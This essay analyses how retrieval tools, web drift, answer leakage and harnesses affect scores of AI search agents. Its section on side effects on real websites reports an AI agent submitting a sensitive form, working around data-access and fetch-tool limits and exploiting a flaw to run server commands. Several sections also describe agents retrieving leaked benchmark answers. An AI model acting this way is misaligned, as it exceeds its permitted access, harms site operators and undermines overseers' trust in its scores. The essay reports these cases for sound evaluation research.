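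A proper test would train two copies of one model identically except for the search tool, then test each copy with both tools. The newer evidence is mixed. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) finds that small agents trained on stored or simulated web pages consistently do worse than those trained on the live web, but it compares agents from separate projects that also differ in other ways. *OffSeeker* (2026) reports competitive results on six benchmarks for an 8-billion-parameter model that learned from prepared examples without running any searches during training, so training on the live web may help but doesn't seem necessary.

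If training does tie an agent to one kind of tool, giving every agent the same tool would still favour some of them. A local Wikipedia index would favour agents like Search-R1, and live search would favour agents like DeepResearcher.

### Drift

When the web changes, agents tested months apart face different tasks even if the questions are the same. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about how many accounts of chess masters and grandmasters chess.com reported closing in 2024. Nobody had published the total when the question was written, so an agent had to work it out from other figures. If a blogger publishes the total, an agent can find it with a single search. A question can also become harder if a page with the necessary information disappears.

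Small changes of this kind can add up to a visible difference in scores. The invented agent from the first section with a weak memory (a = 0.9, b = 0.05) scores 47.5% when web search finds the evidence for half the questions. If new pages raise that share to 55%, its score rises to 51.8%, although neither the model nor the search service has changed.

### Leaked answers

The web also contains copies of popular benchmarks, so an agent can find leaked answers while it searches. This is called search-time contamination. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) measured it in three research agents from the search company Perplexity. The researchers logged every source and flagged a question if an agent retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. This happened on about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1.0% to 1.2%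 of those in SimpleQA (a set of short factual questions) and 1.9% to 4.2% of those in GPQA. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in a leaked copy and gave that instead.

Agents scored higher on the flagged questions in Humanity's Last Exam, but those questions might have been easier. To check, Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the leaked copies added about half a point to the score on the whole exam (3.4% of 15). Han and colleagues warn that even small leaks can affect rankings, since only 2.2 points separated o3 from o4-mini on the exam, though half a point would not have reversed that order.

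Answers may also leak from sites other than Hugging Face. When Han and colleagues limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell. The later pages must have raised scores, though some may have been legitimate sources rather than copied answers.

Date filters are also unreliable. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested them with forecasting questions about events that had already happened. Google's filter let through at least one page with major information from after the cutoff for 71% of questions, and DuckDuckGo's did so for 81%. Pages gave the answer outright for 41% of questions with Google and 55% with DuckDuckGo. A model using pages with leaks had a Brier score (the average squared error of its probability forecasts) of 0.10, compared with 0.24 when it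 used pages without leaks. Always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions gives a score of 0.25, so nearly all of the model's apparent skill came from the leaks.

How often agents find leaks depends on the search tool. In Han and colleagues' tests, agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved Hugging Face pages, perhaps because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. A filter that looks only for canary strings would miss some leaks, because some people had removed those strings from their copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA.

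### Three levels of leak

A page on Hugging Face may not contain the answer, and a page elsewhere may. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, therefore distinguish three levels of leak and use a different detector for each:

- Benchmark metadata leakage occurs when a search returns an address that seems to belong to a benchmark or an exam site. The detector compares addresses with a list of site names and keywords.
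- Question-context leakage occurs when a page contains the question's wording or very specific context for it, but not the answer. The detector finds the longest stretch of text that the page shares with the question and divides it by the question's length.
- Explicit answer leakage occurs when a page contains both the question and its correct answer. A model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reads the page and must find a long passage copied from the question with the answer beside it.

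On 160 questions that people had also labelled, the third detector found 83% of the explicit leaks and raised no false alarms. On another benchmark, about 95% of the leaks it flagged were real.

Wang and colleagues ran Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical and scientific questions. The second column of numbers shows the share of questions with an explicit answer leak.

| Benchmark | Questions | Answer leaked (%) | Score without search (%) | Score with search (%) |
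|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3 | 72.5 | 87.3 |
| MMLU, medical | 544 | 7.7 | 92.0 | 94.9 |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0 | 73.2 | 76.2 |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7 | 89.0 | 91.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and chemistry | 149 | 2.0 | 15.4 | 24.8 |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9 | 28.5 | 40.6 |

The agent clearly used the leaked answers. On MedMCQA, its provisional answer was correct 19% of the time just before it found a leak and 79% just after. The first figure is low partly because Wang and colleagues counted a missing provisional answer as wrong.

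Their headline finding is that leaks can inflate scores by up to 4%. This figure seems to come from Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on questions without a suspicious address. But only three of the 149 questions had an explicit answer leak, and those leaks could add at most 2 points to the score. The address detector is also very broad. It flags any address with a word such as "test" or "question" in it. The agent got 21 of the 72 flagged questions right and 16 of the 77 others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

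MedMCQA gives a better estimate because it has 507 questions with explicit leaks. The agent answered about 95% of these correctly and about 85% of the rest. If the two groups were equally difficult, the leaks raised the overall score by about 2.5 points, or a sixth of the gain from search. If the leaked questions were harder than the rest, the leaks added more. Blocking the leaked pages and rerunning the same questions, as Han and colleagues did, would give a more reliable figure.

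Frequent leaks don't always change a score much. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without.

Specialist sources can leak answers too. Valyu's research agent, which appears to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, retrieved no leaked answers on the same 100 questions. But on 100 questions from PubMedQA, which is built from PubMed abstracts, Wang and colleagues report leaks for 78% in one part of the paper and 65% in another. However, PubMedQA normally supplies the relevant abstract with each question. If the agent found only that abstract, it retrieved the right evidence, so calling this a leak seems too harsh.

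### Side effects on real websites

An agent on the live web can act on real websites as well as read them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data access, evaded limits on its own page-fetching tool, or exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some cases involved websites run by US government agencies.

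Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the security incidents it had reported in July and September. Even so, it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

An agent that evades a fetch tool's limits could also affect benchmark scores, because fetching a page through a substitute address may bypass an evaluator's blocklist.

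### RetroSearch: frozen pages with a live ranking

Deep Research Bench tries to avoid drift by storing web pages in advance. Its 89 tasks come partly from research that its developer, FutureSearch, does for clients. For each task, Bosse and colleagues ran many related searches and saved the pages they found. The typical number per task ranged from about 10,000 for checking a claim to 111,000 for gathering evidence on a broad question.

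Agents reach these pages through a tool called RetroSearch, which handles each query in five steps:

1. It sends the query to Serper, a live service that returns Google results.
2. It looks for each result in the stored collection and in other archives, including Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.
3. It removes any result for which it has no stored page.
4. A model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, writes a new snippet from the beginning of each stored page.
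5. The agent receives the remaining results in Google's usual format.

RetroSearch therefore freezes the pages but still relies on Google's live ranking. If Google stops returning a stored page for a query, the agent won't find it with that query. New pages may also push older ones out of the results, and because RetroSearch removes the new pages, the agent could get a shorter list. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that the live ranking may carry information from after the pages were saved, but they assume the effect is minimal.

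They describe agents with RetroSearch as performing "comparably" to agents on the live web. They ran each model twice per task with each tool, all within two months. Scores range from 0 to 1.

| Model | Live web | RetroSearch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.51 | 0.46 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.48 | 0.39 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.45 | 0.46 | +0.01 |
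| GPT-4.1 | 0.42 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.41 | 0.34 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| Mistral Small | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.27 | 0.23 | −0.04 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.20 | 0.24 | +0.04 |

Nine of the eleven models scored lower with RetroSearch, and the average fell from 0.39 to 0.35. Missing pages are a likely cause, and the rewritten snippets may have contributed. The model rankings with RetroSearch and the live web are similar, with a rank correlation of 0.92, so RetroSearch separates strong models from weak ones about as well as the live web does.

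It is less reliable for close comparisons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.03 on the live web and trails it by 0.07 with RetroSearch. With only 89 tasks and two runs, that reversal may be due to chance. Comparing one model's RetroSearch score with another's live score would be even less reliable, because it would put o3 below both versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

FutureSearch still uses stored pages. Between June and August 2026, it used a frozen web corpus to test agents on 2,386 forecasting questions about events whose outcomes were already known. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, explains that the agents can't look up the answers and evaluators don't have to wait for events to happen. The leaks El Lahib and colleagues found in date filters are a good reason to prefer stored pages to filtered live search.

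### DeepResearchGym: frozen pages and a frozen ranking

A search tool can also keep its results stable by ranking stored pages itself. *DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) offers free search over two public collections. One is the English part of ClueWeb22-B, about 87 million frequently visited pages collected in 2022. The other is more than 180 million pages from FineWeb, collected in late 2024. An embedding model ranks the pages, and a second tool returns the saved text of any page the agent requests.

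Five systems wrote reports on 1,000 questions from Bing's search logs, once using their usual commercial search service and once using the stored ClueWeb22 pages. The scores measure how many of the expected key points each system's reports covered.

| System | Commercial search (%) | Stored pages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher | 60.6 | 64.7 |
| HuggingFace DeepSearch | 33.0 | 35.2 |
| OpenDeepSearch | 32.9 | 42.8 |
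| Search-o1 | 28.9 | 29.9 |
| Search-R1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |

Four of the five systems did better with the stored pages, whereas most models did worse with RetroSearch. But the key points used for scoring come from pages that Bing users clicked, and the dataset records those clicks for pages in ClueWeb22. ClueWeb22 therefore has an advantage because it contains the pages the key points come from, just as BrowseComp-Plus contains its evidence documents.

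Ning and colleagues conclude that systems generally keep their ranking. This is true except in the middle of the table, where HuggingFace DeepSearch and OpenDeepSearch tied when using commercial search but were 7.6 points apart when using stored pages. Citation precision (how well the cited pages support the claims) also fell by about 4 points for the two systems that regularly cited sources.

Results from the two kinds of search agreed less on individual questions. For the stronger systems, coverage of key points correlated moderately to highly across the two tools, but citation quality showed no clear pattern. A question that produced well-supported claims with one tool often produced poorly supported ones with the other.

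These results compare finished reports, so they don't show whether the stored search ranks pages as well as a commercial engine. When the stored search was tested on its own, its first 100 results included an average of 78% of the pages users had clicked. Ning and colleagues don't give this figure for the commercial services.

### What stored pages lose

Stored pages go out of date as the web changes. The collections in DeepResearchGym stop in 2022 and 2024, so they can't support questions about 2026 such as those in LiveBrowseComp. Their age protects against some leaks, since pages collected in 2024 can't contain a copy of a benchmark published in 2025. The collections may still contain older benchmarks, but the evaluator can search for copies once and remove them permanently.

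Most stored collections also lose the interactive parts of the web. *Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes agents that control a browser to fill in forms, click through results, download files and run a page's scripts to reveal hidden sections. RetroSearch returns only text. The drop of about 0.03 in its average score doesn't include this loss, because Bosse and colleagues' agents could only search and read on the live web too. An agent that can operate a browser might lose much more, but limiting it to saved text also prevents it from submitting forms on other people's websites.

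Some pages never enter the collection. Bosse and colleagues note that most news sites block Common Crawl, and that their own searches may have missed pages an agent would want. If a missing page holds the answer, every agent that needs it fails. If a missing page holds a convincing wrong answer, the task becomes easier than it would be on the web. They consider the second problem harder to prevent, because they know the route to the correct answer but can't predict all the wrong ones. Stored collections also remove temporary faults, such as sites that are down, which a real user's agent would have to handle.

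Stored pages, like a date limit on search, don't stop newer models from using later facts from their training data, so Bosse and colleagues expect to collect new pages and rerun the whole benchmark from time to time.

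## How to control for the retrieval tool in a comparison

A comparison of search agents may aim to find the better model, search tool or complete product, and this objective determines what has to stay fixed. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), draft guidance from the US standards agency, includes defining the objective in the first stage of an evaluation.

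| Question | What stays fixed | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model is better? | Search tool and harness | Model | GPT-5 and o3 with one retriever on BrowseComp-Plus |
| Which search tool is better? | Model and harness | Search tool | Brave, Tavily and Firecrawl with GPT-5.4 |
| Which product is better? | Questions and scoring | Everything else | OpenAI's and Anthropic's own search agents on LiveNewsBench |

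*DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of professional research tasks, separately lists complete research products, models with built-in search, and models in one shared framework. The framework seems to affect the score. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 11.7 points higher in LangChain's Open Deep Research harness, which searched with Tavily, than in the shared framework, but that test had only 24 cases and the two harnesses had different budgets.

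### A common tool or each system's best tool

To compare models, an evaluator can give them all the same search tool or let each use the tool that suits it best. With a shared tool, one model's higher score can't be due to a better index. *LifeSearch* (2026) takes this approach, running every model in one harness with Serper for search and Jina Reader for opening pages. AstaBench's "standard" label serves the same purpose.

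But a shared tool may suit some models better than others. *MindWatcher* (2025) found that the search engine used in training changed how a model searched and called tools. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a similar result for harnesses, in which models trained on examples from one harness lost up to 29 points in another. A shared Google tool could therefore favour a model trained with Google results.

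This disadvantage isn't inevitable. *SAGE: Steerable Agentic Data Generation for Deep Search with Execution Feedback* (2026), which is unrelated to the SAGE benchmark described earlier, trained small agents on a fixed copy of Wikipedia and tested them with Google. The paper reports promising signs that the training carried over, although its 3-billion-parameter model scored only 1% on BrowseComp.

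Letting each system use its best tool is closer to how people use these products, since few customers would pair a model with a search service that suits it badly. But it also gives the model credit for work the tool does. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in their own data-collection benchmark. The harness fetched every page, retried failed requests and removed duplicates. Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. When the models had to do this work themselves and the researchers checked the submitted records against the correct ones, eight models scored between 0 and 0.97 out of 1.

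A shared retrieval tool can hide differences between models if it handles most of the task. For example, three models using Daloopa's financial database scored within 2 points of each other.

Finding each system's best tool also takes some testing, since the developer's own tool may not be the best. All four models in the Vals index scored higher with Exa than with native search. The evidence on harnesses is mixed. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen did better with the harness associated with their own model family than with a neutral one, while GLM did worse. These results held in all three repetitions.

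Reporting an agent's highest score across several tools also inflates the result. Suppose four tools are equally good and an agent answers 25% of 100 questions correctly with each, on average. If the scores with any two tools correlate about as strongly as Brave's and Tavily's did for GPT-5.4, the best of the four scores will average about 28%. Evaluators can avoid this bias by choosing the tool on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

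Running every model with every tool shows how the models compare on the same tool and which tool works best for each model. If the models rank the same way when they share a tool as when each uses its best one, the choice between these two comparisons matters little.

### A procedure for separating the tool from the model

The smallest useful experiment runs each of two models with the same two tools. Zhang and colleagues, who argued for harness disclosure, recommend the same minimum design for comparing harnesses, with task order, scoring and stopping rules held constant. This design shows whether the models' ranking depends on the tool, as it does for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp-Plus. It takes twice as many runs as a comparison with one tool.

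Comparing closed-book, evidence-blocked and oracle runs separates the effect of the model's memory from the effects of searching and reading. All three runs need the same instructions about guessing, which LiveBrowseComp's closed-book and evidence-blocked runs did not have.

Closed-book runs take little effort, but the other two require a list of supporting documents. Compiling that list for BrowseComp-Plus took students more than 400 hours. Evidence blocking is also only approximate on the live web, because another site may repeat the same fact.

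Search limits should be the same for every tool and high enough that agents rarely reach them. In *AgentIR* (2026), replacing BM25 with a retriever trained for research agents cut average searches per question from 32.9 to 25.9. A limit of 30 would have stopped many more runs with BM25 than with the trained retriever, so the gap in scores would have reflected the limit as well as BM25's worse ranking. Higher limits cost more. Even with high limits, the evaluator should report how often agents reached them.

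The amount of text per result and the way agents open pages should also match. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* gives its agent separate tools for searching, reading more results and reading a document, while the agents it compares against have one tool that returns the top five results. A score gap may come from the retriever or from the extra reading tools. But making snippets the same length could remove the main advantage of a service that is good at choosing what to show. If customers care about that advantage, the evaluator can run the service again with its normal settings.

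All tools should have the same cutoff date for documents, and the evaluator should alternate between tools so that a slow hour or a news event doesn't affect only one.

Leaked answers can make a tool look better than it is. In Liu and Han's early coding tests, agents with web access fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models. Liu and Han discarded those runs and disconnected the agents from the internet. A web-search test can't disconnect its agents, so it needs one blocklist for all tools and a check of every transcript. The blocklist will also remove some legitimate pages, and someone has to review the flagged cases.

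Evaluators should log tool failures separately from wrong answers. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses, and some attempts ended in an error when a page fetch failed. The error mostly affected Claude models in two of the harnesses. On the harder questions, the gap between Claude Opus 4.7's best and worst harness was 14 points when those attempts were counted as wrong and 28 when they were left out. On the easier questions, leaving them out shrank the gap from 13 points to 3. Evaluators should report both figures, because customers would experience the failures too, and leaving out the failed attempts may remove questions that need more page fetches.

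Repeated runs show how much scores change by chance. Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice in each of three coding harnesses on 445 tasks. In the first run, the three scores were within 0.2 points. In the second, one harness trailed another by 3.4 points, which was statistically significant when they analysed that run alone. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant. Repeating the main experiment once doubles its cost.

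Finally, the evaluator should publish the configuration. Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" with seven parts, including the tools, step limits, context management and checks on the agent's output. For a search benchmark, the card should also list the provider, the exact setting, the test dates, the number of results, the text shown for each, the page reader, the blocklist and the retry rules. This takes very little work and lets readers see whether two scores came from similar tests, even if they can't reproduce a commercial search. Publishing the result for each question would also let others compare the systems in more detail.

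### A statistical model for the scores

The results of the crossed experiment can go into one model:

score ~ model × tool + (1 | task)

The symbol "~" means "depends on". The multiplication sign includes the effects of the model, the tool and the interaction between them. The last term gives each question its own difficulty, which is the same for all the agents. Statisticians call it a random intercept because it treats the difficulties as draws from a wider distribution. Vals AI's analysis also allowed for difficulty, but it had no terms for the language model or the interaction.

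For an invented example, take two models that each answer the same 400 questions with two tools.

| | Web search (%) | Local retrieval (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Model B | 45 | 50 | 5 |

With model A and web search as the starting point, the four effects in percentage points are:

- baseline: 40
- model B instead of A, with web search: +5
- local retrieval instead of web search, with model A: +20
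- interaction: −15

Model B's score with local retrieval is 40 + 5 + 20 − 15 = 50. The 40 is model A's score with web search, the 5 is B's lead with web search, and the 20 is A's gain from switching to local retrieval. The 15 is subtracted because B gains 15 points less than A from the switch. B therefore leads by 5 points with web search, but A leads by 10 with local retrieval. A leaderboard that tested A with local retrieval and B with web search would show A ahead by 15, which is more than its lead when both models use local retrieval.

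If the results of any two runs have a correlation of 0.4 across questions, the 95% interval for the interaction is about −22 to −8 points. The interval for Model B's 5-point lead with web search runs from just below 0 to about 10. The evaluator can be confident that the tool changes the gap between the models but can't be sure that B is better with web search.

Since each answer is either right or wrong, the statistical model is usually logistic. It predicts the log-odds of a correct answer, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Whether there is an interaction can depend on the scale. A tool that doubles the odds raises one model from 10% to 18% and another from 50% to 67%. The gains are 8 and 17 points, so there is an interaction in points but not in log-odds. Evaluators should report the interaction in points too, since most readers care about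 the number of correct answers.

Starace used a logistic model of this kind for the GAIA results and found strong evidence that the effect of the harness differed between models (p < 0.0001).

A single difficulty term is often too simple for search. One index may hold the evidence for a question while another lacks it, so the tool's effect varies by question. If the evaluator runs each combination several times, the simple model treats the repeats as more independent than they are and makes the intervals too narrow. The evaluator can instead let the tool's effect vary by question, or estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole questions along with all their runs.

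"Tool" must also mean the same thing for every model, which rules out "native search" as a category.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) fits statistical models to results from 22 language models, treating question difficulty as random. It separates accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider set is less certain because another sample of questions might have been easier or harder. These statistical models can give narrower intervals than simple averages, but only if their extra assumptions hold.

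### How many questions are enough

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a gap between two systems:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

Here δ is the gap and V is the variance of the difference between the two systems' scores on a question. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real gap of size δ, at 80%.

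At 25% accuracy, one system's score on a question has a variance of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the two systems answer different questions, their variances add up to 0.375. Detecting a 5-point gap then requires 7.85 × 0.375 / 0.05², or about 1,180 questions per system. If the better system's accuracy is 30%, the number rises to about 1,250.

A comparison needs fewer questions if both systems answer the same ones, because differences in difficulty partly cancel out. If the correlation between their scores is 0.5, V halves and about 590 questions are enough. For answers marked right or wrong, V is roughly the share of questions on which only one system is correct. Brave and Tavily differed in this way on 22 of Selvam and Ghosh's 100 questions, so V was about 0.22. The rest of the table uses that figure.

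| Aim, with accuracy near 25% | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Detect a 5-point gap, different questions | 1,180 per system |
| Detect a 5-point gap, same questions | 690 |
| Detect a 3-point gap, same questions | 1,920 |
| Detect a 5-point interaction between two models and two tools | 1,380 |
| Show that two equally good tools differ by less than 3 points | 2,570 |

Detecting an interaction takes twice as many questions as detecting a simple gap of the same size, because an interaction compares two differences, each with its own noise. Showing that tools are equivalent takes even more questions. With 100 questions, a comparison like the one between Brave and Tavily would reliably detect only gaps of about 13 points or more.

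Repeating runs also helps, though less than adding questions would if the total number of answers stayed the same. In Miller's example with 198 questions, increasing the runs per model from one to ten reduces the smallest detectable gap from 12.9 points to 6.8 by Miller's formula. The published figures are 13.2 and 7.5 because of an arithmetic error. Further runs would add little because they can't reduce the uncertainty from having only 198 questions.

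Many published error margins are probably too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors from typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If the true standard error is twice the reported one, the evaluator needs four times as many questions to reach the reported precision.

When many systems are compared, some gaps will look significant by chance. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) offers free software that corrects for this and runs paired tests. Chandrahas used it to compare nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. Even with that many questions, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking weren't significant after correction.

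### Retrieval among other harness effects

Most recent studies of harness effects concern coding and other computer tasks, and they disagree about the size of the effects. Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on 100 programming tasks. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13.0 points, while the models were only 2.5 to 5.0 points apart within any harness. They report that harnesses produced 7.8 times as much variance as models, and that changing the harness reversed the order of two models in six of nine possible comparisons.

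Zhang and colleagues made a high ratio likely by choosing models that were close together on a coding leaderboard and harnesses that ranged from minimal to elaborate. Under the three-part split described in the first section, the harness accounts for 88% of the variance in the nine scores, the interaction for 9% and the model for 3%. In each of the six reversals, the model lead in one of the two harnesses is at most 2.5 points, which could easily be chance with 100 tasks and two runs.

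*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 combinations of model and harness on three benchmarks and found a much larger reversal. On 63 command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 and GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in the OpenHands harness, but in the PI harness Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. Claude's lead in OpenHands could be due to chance, but the gap between the models shifted by 38 percentage points between the harnesses, roughly three times the standard error of that shift. As in the invented example, the evidence for an interaction between model and harness is stronger than the evidence for a reversal.

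PI has no default time limit on commands, so a stuck command could use up the rest of a run. GPT often set its own limits. This difference is a plausible cause of the interaction, although Li, Zhou and colleagues don't show that it explains the whole shift.

Liu and Han found much smaller differences. They ran seven models in three widely used coding harnesses and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On 45 hard tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the same harness. Changing the model altered 26%. On their larger set of tasks, the results ruled out a gap of more than 5 points in eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses.

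But the OpenCode harness was an exception. It trailed the others by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it didn't let the model continue after a response reached the length limit. It also led another harness by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks.

Two other studies also found that the harness had little effect on average scores or rankings. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), three models ranked in the same order in three harness settings. *Harness or Model?* (2026) tested two models, each in its developer's harness and in a neutral one. Each model's scores differed by 1.25 points between harnesses, in opposite directions for the two models. But the interval for Claude Opus 4.8's difference ran from −10.0 to +7.5 points, so that study can't show that the harnesses are equivalent.

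These results suggest that established coding harnesses often perform alike unless one handles a particular model's habits badly. Retrieval tools may differ more, because a search agent can lose access to the evidence, while a coding agent can usually read the same files in any harness. On the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus, a better retriever raised GPT-5's score by 14 points, well above the gap of roughly 5 points that a paired test of that size can detect. Good commercial search services often differ by much less, so comparing them requires a repeat run.

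### Objections to harness studies and to the cost of controls

Harness studies often change several things at once. Li, Zhou and colleagues, who counted only one run per task, acknowledge that they didn't fully match tools and budgets, so their results can't isolate any one component. Wang and Huang (2026) say in *Mingbird* that their comparison of four harnesses for small models can't isolate individual components either. To measure one component, they switched off five of their harness's six checks on whether a task was finished, which lowered the score by 0.15 out of 1.

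Starace's largest harness effect may partly be a retrieval effect. The 28-point gap for Opus 4.7 is between a harness that used a web browser and one that used a search tool. The third harness had the same search tool as the second, and its estimated benefit for Opus was almost identical (1.29 against 1.20 in log-odds), so the main difference for this model was between the browser harness and the two with search. The browser harness also lacked a text editor and organised its steps differently, so the search tool may not explain the whole gap.

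Tool swaps can also change several things at once, though running two retrievers on one corpus isolates the ranking method.

A more practical objection to these controls is their cost. An evaluator who tests two models with two local retrievers on the 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions, running each combination three times, needs 12 passes through the benchmark. Closed-book and oracle tests add four passes, and blocking the evidence for each combination adds another four. At $400 per pass, which is what GPT-5 cost with BM25, the 20 passes would cost at most about $8,000, compared with $800 for running each model once. A single pass through the Vals index with GPT-5.6 Sol and Exa would cost about $12,500 at the reported average per task.

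Evaluators who can't do this can start with fewer questions. A paired test on 200 random questions can detect a gap of about 9 points between tools, enough to catch an effect as large as the one on BrowseComp-Plus. Starace similarly recommends trying at least one alternative harness to see whether a score depends heavily on the first.
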